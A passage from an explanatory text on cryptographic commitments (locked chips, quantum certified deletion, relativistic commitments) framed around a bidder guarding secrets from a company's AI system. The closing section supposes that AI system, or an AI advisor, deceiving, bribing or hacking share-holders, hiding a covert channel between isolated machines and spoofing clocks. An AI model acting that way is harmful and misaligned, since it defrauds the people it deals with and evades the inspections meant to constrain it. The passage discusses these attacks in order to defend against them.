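Marta records the chip's responses to many inputs, then locks it permanently and gives it to the receiver. She commits by sending photons that carry part of one response, in one of two patterns of directions. The receiver cannot get that response from the locked chip without a key, so the photons look random. At the opening, Marta reveals the response and the key, and the receiver checks both against the chip. Since the response must match the chip, she cannot choose her bits late the way she did with the entangled pair.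 The guarantees hold if nobody can open, alter or unlock the chip. The receiver must also preserve the photons until the opening.

### Proof that the receiver has deleted the commitment

A receiver can always keep a copy of an ordinary string, so nobody can prove that a stored ElGamal commitment is gone. Quantum messages make such a proof possible. Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Everlasting Zero-Knowledge Proof for QMA*, introduced commitments that are statistically binding and whose hiding becomes unconditional once the receiver proves that it has deleted them. Their security proof treats a hash function as random. Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed that assumption and showed how to convert any statistically binding commitment that resists quantum computers. With six photons, the method looks like this:

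1. Marta sends photons that carry the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Photons 1, 3 and 6 are upright and the others diagonal.
2. The upright photons carry an odd number of 1s, so she flips her secret bit, from 0 to 1. She then uses an ordinary binding commitment, such as Naor's, for the flipped bit and the list of directions.
3. To open, she opens that commitment, and the receiver measures the photons to recover her bit.
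4. If the receiver is to delete instead, it measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. Marta checks that photons 2, 4 and 5 gave 0, 1 and 0.

The diagonal measurement destroys the bits on the upright photons, and without those nobody can undo the flip. To keep them, a receiver would have to leave the upright photons alone and still report the right results for the diagonal ones, without knowing which are which. With hundreds of photons, its chance of success is negligible. After a valid report, even an unbounded receiver that breaks Naor's scheme cannot recover the committed bit.

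This is an exception to the earlier observation that nobody can strengthen a commitment's hiding after sending it. If Marta turns down the company's bid without opening the commitment, she can demand a deletion report and need not worry about what the system might compute in ten years.

It does not protect Marta from a system that can already break the ordinary commitment. Such a system would read the list of directions on Monday, measure every photon in its proper direction, learn her bit and still have the right answers for the report. The receiver can also refuse to delete, which leaves Marta with only a computational guarantee. Hiroka and colleagues suggest that the other party could penalize a refusal, so the sale contract might attach a deposit to the report.

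Bartusek and Khurana extend the idea to joint computations on private data. After the computation, the participants can choose whose data to protect permanently, and the others prove that they have deleted it. Permanently protecting everyone's data at once remains impossible.

### Attacks that need no computing

In all of these arrangements, a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms does not help break an unconditional guarantee. A stronger AI system would then look for another attack, and the arrangements differ in how easily it could find one.

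| Arrangement | An attack without computing | When the attack is useful |
|---|---|---|
| One notary with envelopes | steal a copy of the other side's envelope | before the opening to change a price, as long as the secret matters to read one |
| Seven people holding shares | bribe, deceive or hack three of them | the same |
| Two isolated copies | pass the question along a hidden channel | between the question and the opening |
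| Two sites and the speed of light | falsify the receiver's clocks, or steal the questions in advance | only while the exchange is running |
| A locked chip | build in a secret way to unlock it | before handing it over, or whenever the other side holds it |
| Certified deletion | refuse to delete and store the photons | until the ordinary commitment breaks |

The notary and the seven shareholders are the easiest targets, since a system that writes convincing messages or breaks into computers can work on them one at a time. The shareholders may also not be independent. If they all keep their shares with the same cloud provider, or ask the same AI model for advice, one break-in or one dishonest model exposes all seven shares. The notary can reduce his risk by destroying his notes as soon as he seals the envelopes.

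Two isolated copies are worse for Marta, because the company owns both machines and gains if they communicate. She would have to inspect the hardware and the building. A system that knows its own hardware better than she does could still hide a channel in something she would not think to check, such as the load on a shared power supply. The locked chip has a similar problem, since one of the parties may have helped make it.

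The speed of light is the only barrier that no system can get around, and Marta can rely on it without knowing anything about the company's machines. She only has to trust her own friends, clocks and random numbers. Verbanis and colleagues mention that an attacker could disturb the clocks with false GPS signals, and suggest synchronizing them beforehand by carrying a third clock between the sites. For sites 10,000 km apart, with a margin of one millisecond, the clocks can drift by up to about one part in 80 million over a day, and commercial clocks are accurate enough for this.

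The random questions must also be protected. In the Geneva experiment, the receiver's agents shared their random data before the start. If the company's system copied a file of such data, both of its agents would know every question and could open the commitment to any value. Marta's friends can avoid this by drawing each question on the spot with a hardware random number generator, since they need to compare their questions only after the opening.
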